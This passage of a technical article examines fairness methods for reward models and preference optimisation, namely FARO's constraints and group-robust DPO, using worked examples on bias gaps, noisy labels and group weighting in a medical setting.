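The aim is equal ranking accuracy, but training can't adjust a count of right and wrong rankings in small steps, so FARO uses the probabilities instead. Matching probabilities across groups doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. For example, a reward model might rank 80% of group A's pairs correctly, with $p = 0.7$ when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, but only 60% of group B's, with $p = 0.8$ and 0.3. The average is 0.60 in both groups, so demographic parity holds despite a 20-point gap in ranking accuracy. Equalized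 odds can also hold despite such a gap, because it compares the reward model's confidence within the correct and the wrong rankings, not how many there are of each.

To apply a constraint, the researchers solve

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

where $L$ is the usual reward-model loss and $C$ measures how far the groups exceed the permitted differences. The penalty weights $\lambda$ grow for as long as a limit is exceeded. FARO compares every group with one reference group, so if two groups may each be 2 points away from the reference, they may be 4 points away from each other.

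The constraints limit only differences between groups, so they allow levelling down. A reward model that gives every output the same score has $p = 0.5$ everywhere and satisfies all of them. The ordinary loss penalizes that extreme, but training can still narrow a difference by making the rankings for the better-served group less decisive.

Choi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap that remains in new data. This guarantee is weaker when a group is rare, because one term of the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs in the smallest group. That term is ten times as large with 50 pairs as with 5,000.

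### From a fair reward to a fair model

The theorem that Choi and colleagues put at the centre of their argument concerns the model that developers then train with the reward:

$$\Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{plain}}) + \varepsilon$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between groups, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for imperfect training. $\pi_{\mathrm{fair}}$ is the model trained with the constrained reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{plain}}$ is a model trained from the same starting point with an ordinary reward.

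Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't guarantee that the gap will narrow. The inequality would be satisfied if the gap started at 5 points and grew to 12 with the ordinary reward and 11 with the constrained one. The theorem also assumes that the recorded preferences are correct. If a judge often preferred the worse report for one group, a constrained reward model could match the judge's choices equally often in every group and still pass those errors on to the model being trained.

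The proof itself has a weak step. It assumes that a smaller gap in the reward model always leads to a smaller gap in the final model, which is not so when the groups start from different places. Take a model that is right for 80% of group A and 50% of group B, with $\beta = 1$ and two possible outputs. The formula for the best possible model gives these results:

| Reward model's probability for the right output | Final model right, group A | Final model right, group B | Final gap |
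|---|---|---|---|
| 67% in group A, 89% in group B | 89% | 89% | 0 points |
| 80% in both groups | 94% | 80% | 14 points |

The unequal reward closes the gap because it puts more weight on improving results for the group that is behind, whereas the equal reward leaves much of the gap in place.

A second result does compare the final model with the starting one. It limits the growth in the gap to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the drift from the starting model. A drift of 0.02 allows the gap to widen by up to 20 points, and at a drift of 0.5 the limit is 100 points, which is too high to rule out any increase.

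The experiments don't answer the question either. The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences that records the raters' demographics, and tested them mainly on BBQ, the stereotype questions that Elle also used. With demographic parity, the bias score of the small model Gemma-2-2B on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while its accuracy on them barely changed (63.9% and 63.2%). With equalized odds, the bias score fell only to 13.0.

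The reward model picked the answers itself for these scores, so they don't measure how another model would perform after being trained with it. The baseline was also the original language model rather than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

### When nobody knows the patient's group

FARO's constraints require a group label for every preference pair. Race data is often missing or incomplete in health records, according to UHN Research's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, which describes an attempt to predict race from clinicians' notes. Choi and colleagues suggest that a classifier or language model could infer the missing attributes.

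Errors in guessed group labels make the measured gap smaller than the true gap. If 20% of the patients in each of two equally large groups had the wrong label, a true gap of 15 points would be measured as 9. A method that reduced the measured gap to 2 points could leave a true gap of about 3. EQPO uses clusters instead of labels, but the clusters may not match patient groups.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

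Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, changed the objective of DPO. They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization. Instead of the average loss over all pairs, their version minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g\, L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

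$D_g$ contains group $g$'s pairs, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. MaxMin-RLHF has a similar goal but needs a separate reward model for each cluster of raters.

Putting all the weight on one group at a time would make training jump back and forth, so the weights change gradually. In the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, each step multiplies a group's weight by a factor that depends on its loss and then rescales the weights:

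$$\alpha_g^{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{\alpha_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h \alpha_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The next table shows one step with invented losses and a step size of $\eta = 0.5$, the value the researchers used in simulations with DPO. Group B's loss of 0.69 means that the model has not yet learned anything from that group's pairs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 900 | 100 |
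| Average loss | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Weight before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight times $e^{0.5 \times \text{loss}}$ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The model then takes a training step with the new weights. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, group B's weight would reach 0.81, compared with 0.10 in ordinary DPO.

The method also adds each example's group to the prompt. This helps when the right output differs between groups, as in the example of smokers with a spot on the lung, but it makes errors in one group's rankings easier for the model to learn.

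Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on opinions, where groups can legitimately differ. They trained Gemma-2B to predict the most popular answers to survey questions in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They compared the group-robust version with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin in each pair. The group-robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and its losses differed less between countries. The results are averages over five runs, but the test set had only about 30 to 70 questions per country.

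The two groups that did worst in the experiment were already behind after SFT. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting by group size alone would not have given it extra weight. In simulations where groups differed only in size, the robust method was at most slightly better than giving small groups more weight. It helped more when one group's preferences were harder to learn.

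### Small groups, noisy rankings and the better-served group

Putting heavy weights on a few pairs makes overfitting more likely. After the single step in the table, each of group B's 100 pairs counts about ten times as much as one of group A's, and after ten steps almost 40 times as much. The model can then lower group B's loss by memorising those pairs without getting better on new patients. In some of Ramesh and colleagues' simulations, the robust version of IPO overfitted and chose worse outputs for the worst-served group than ordinary IPO did, even though it had a lower validation loss.

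The update rule also gives more weight to groups with noisier rankings, though the researchers didn't test this. Suppose a judge reverses 5% of the rankings in group A and 25% in group B, and every pair is otherwise clear-cut. A model that has learned everything useful still has an average loss of at least 0.20 in group A and 0.56 in group B. With a step size of 0.5, another 20 steps would raise group B's weight from 0.50 to 0.97, although there is nothing left to learn except the judge's mistakes. A smaller step size would only slow this down.

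The min-max objective also allows levelling down, though for a different reason than in FARO. An equality constraint can reward a loss of quality in the better-served group. The min-max objective never rewards such a loss, but it doesn't penalize it until that group becomes the worst-served. In the example with noisy rankings, group A's loss could rise from 0.20 to 0.55 without changing the objective.

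Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise for cases where focusing on the worst group harms average performance:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

The $\mu_g$ are fixed weights, and $\chi$ sets how much the worst group matters. With $\chi = 0.5$ and equal weights for two groups, the same rise in group A's loss would add about 0.09 to the total, so training would penalize it. The researchers leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. For a model used on patients, a developer could choose $\chi$ by checking each group's sensitivity on images that radiologists have read independently, and rejecting any value that lowers sensitivity for any group.
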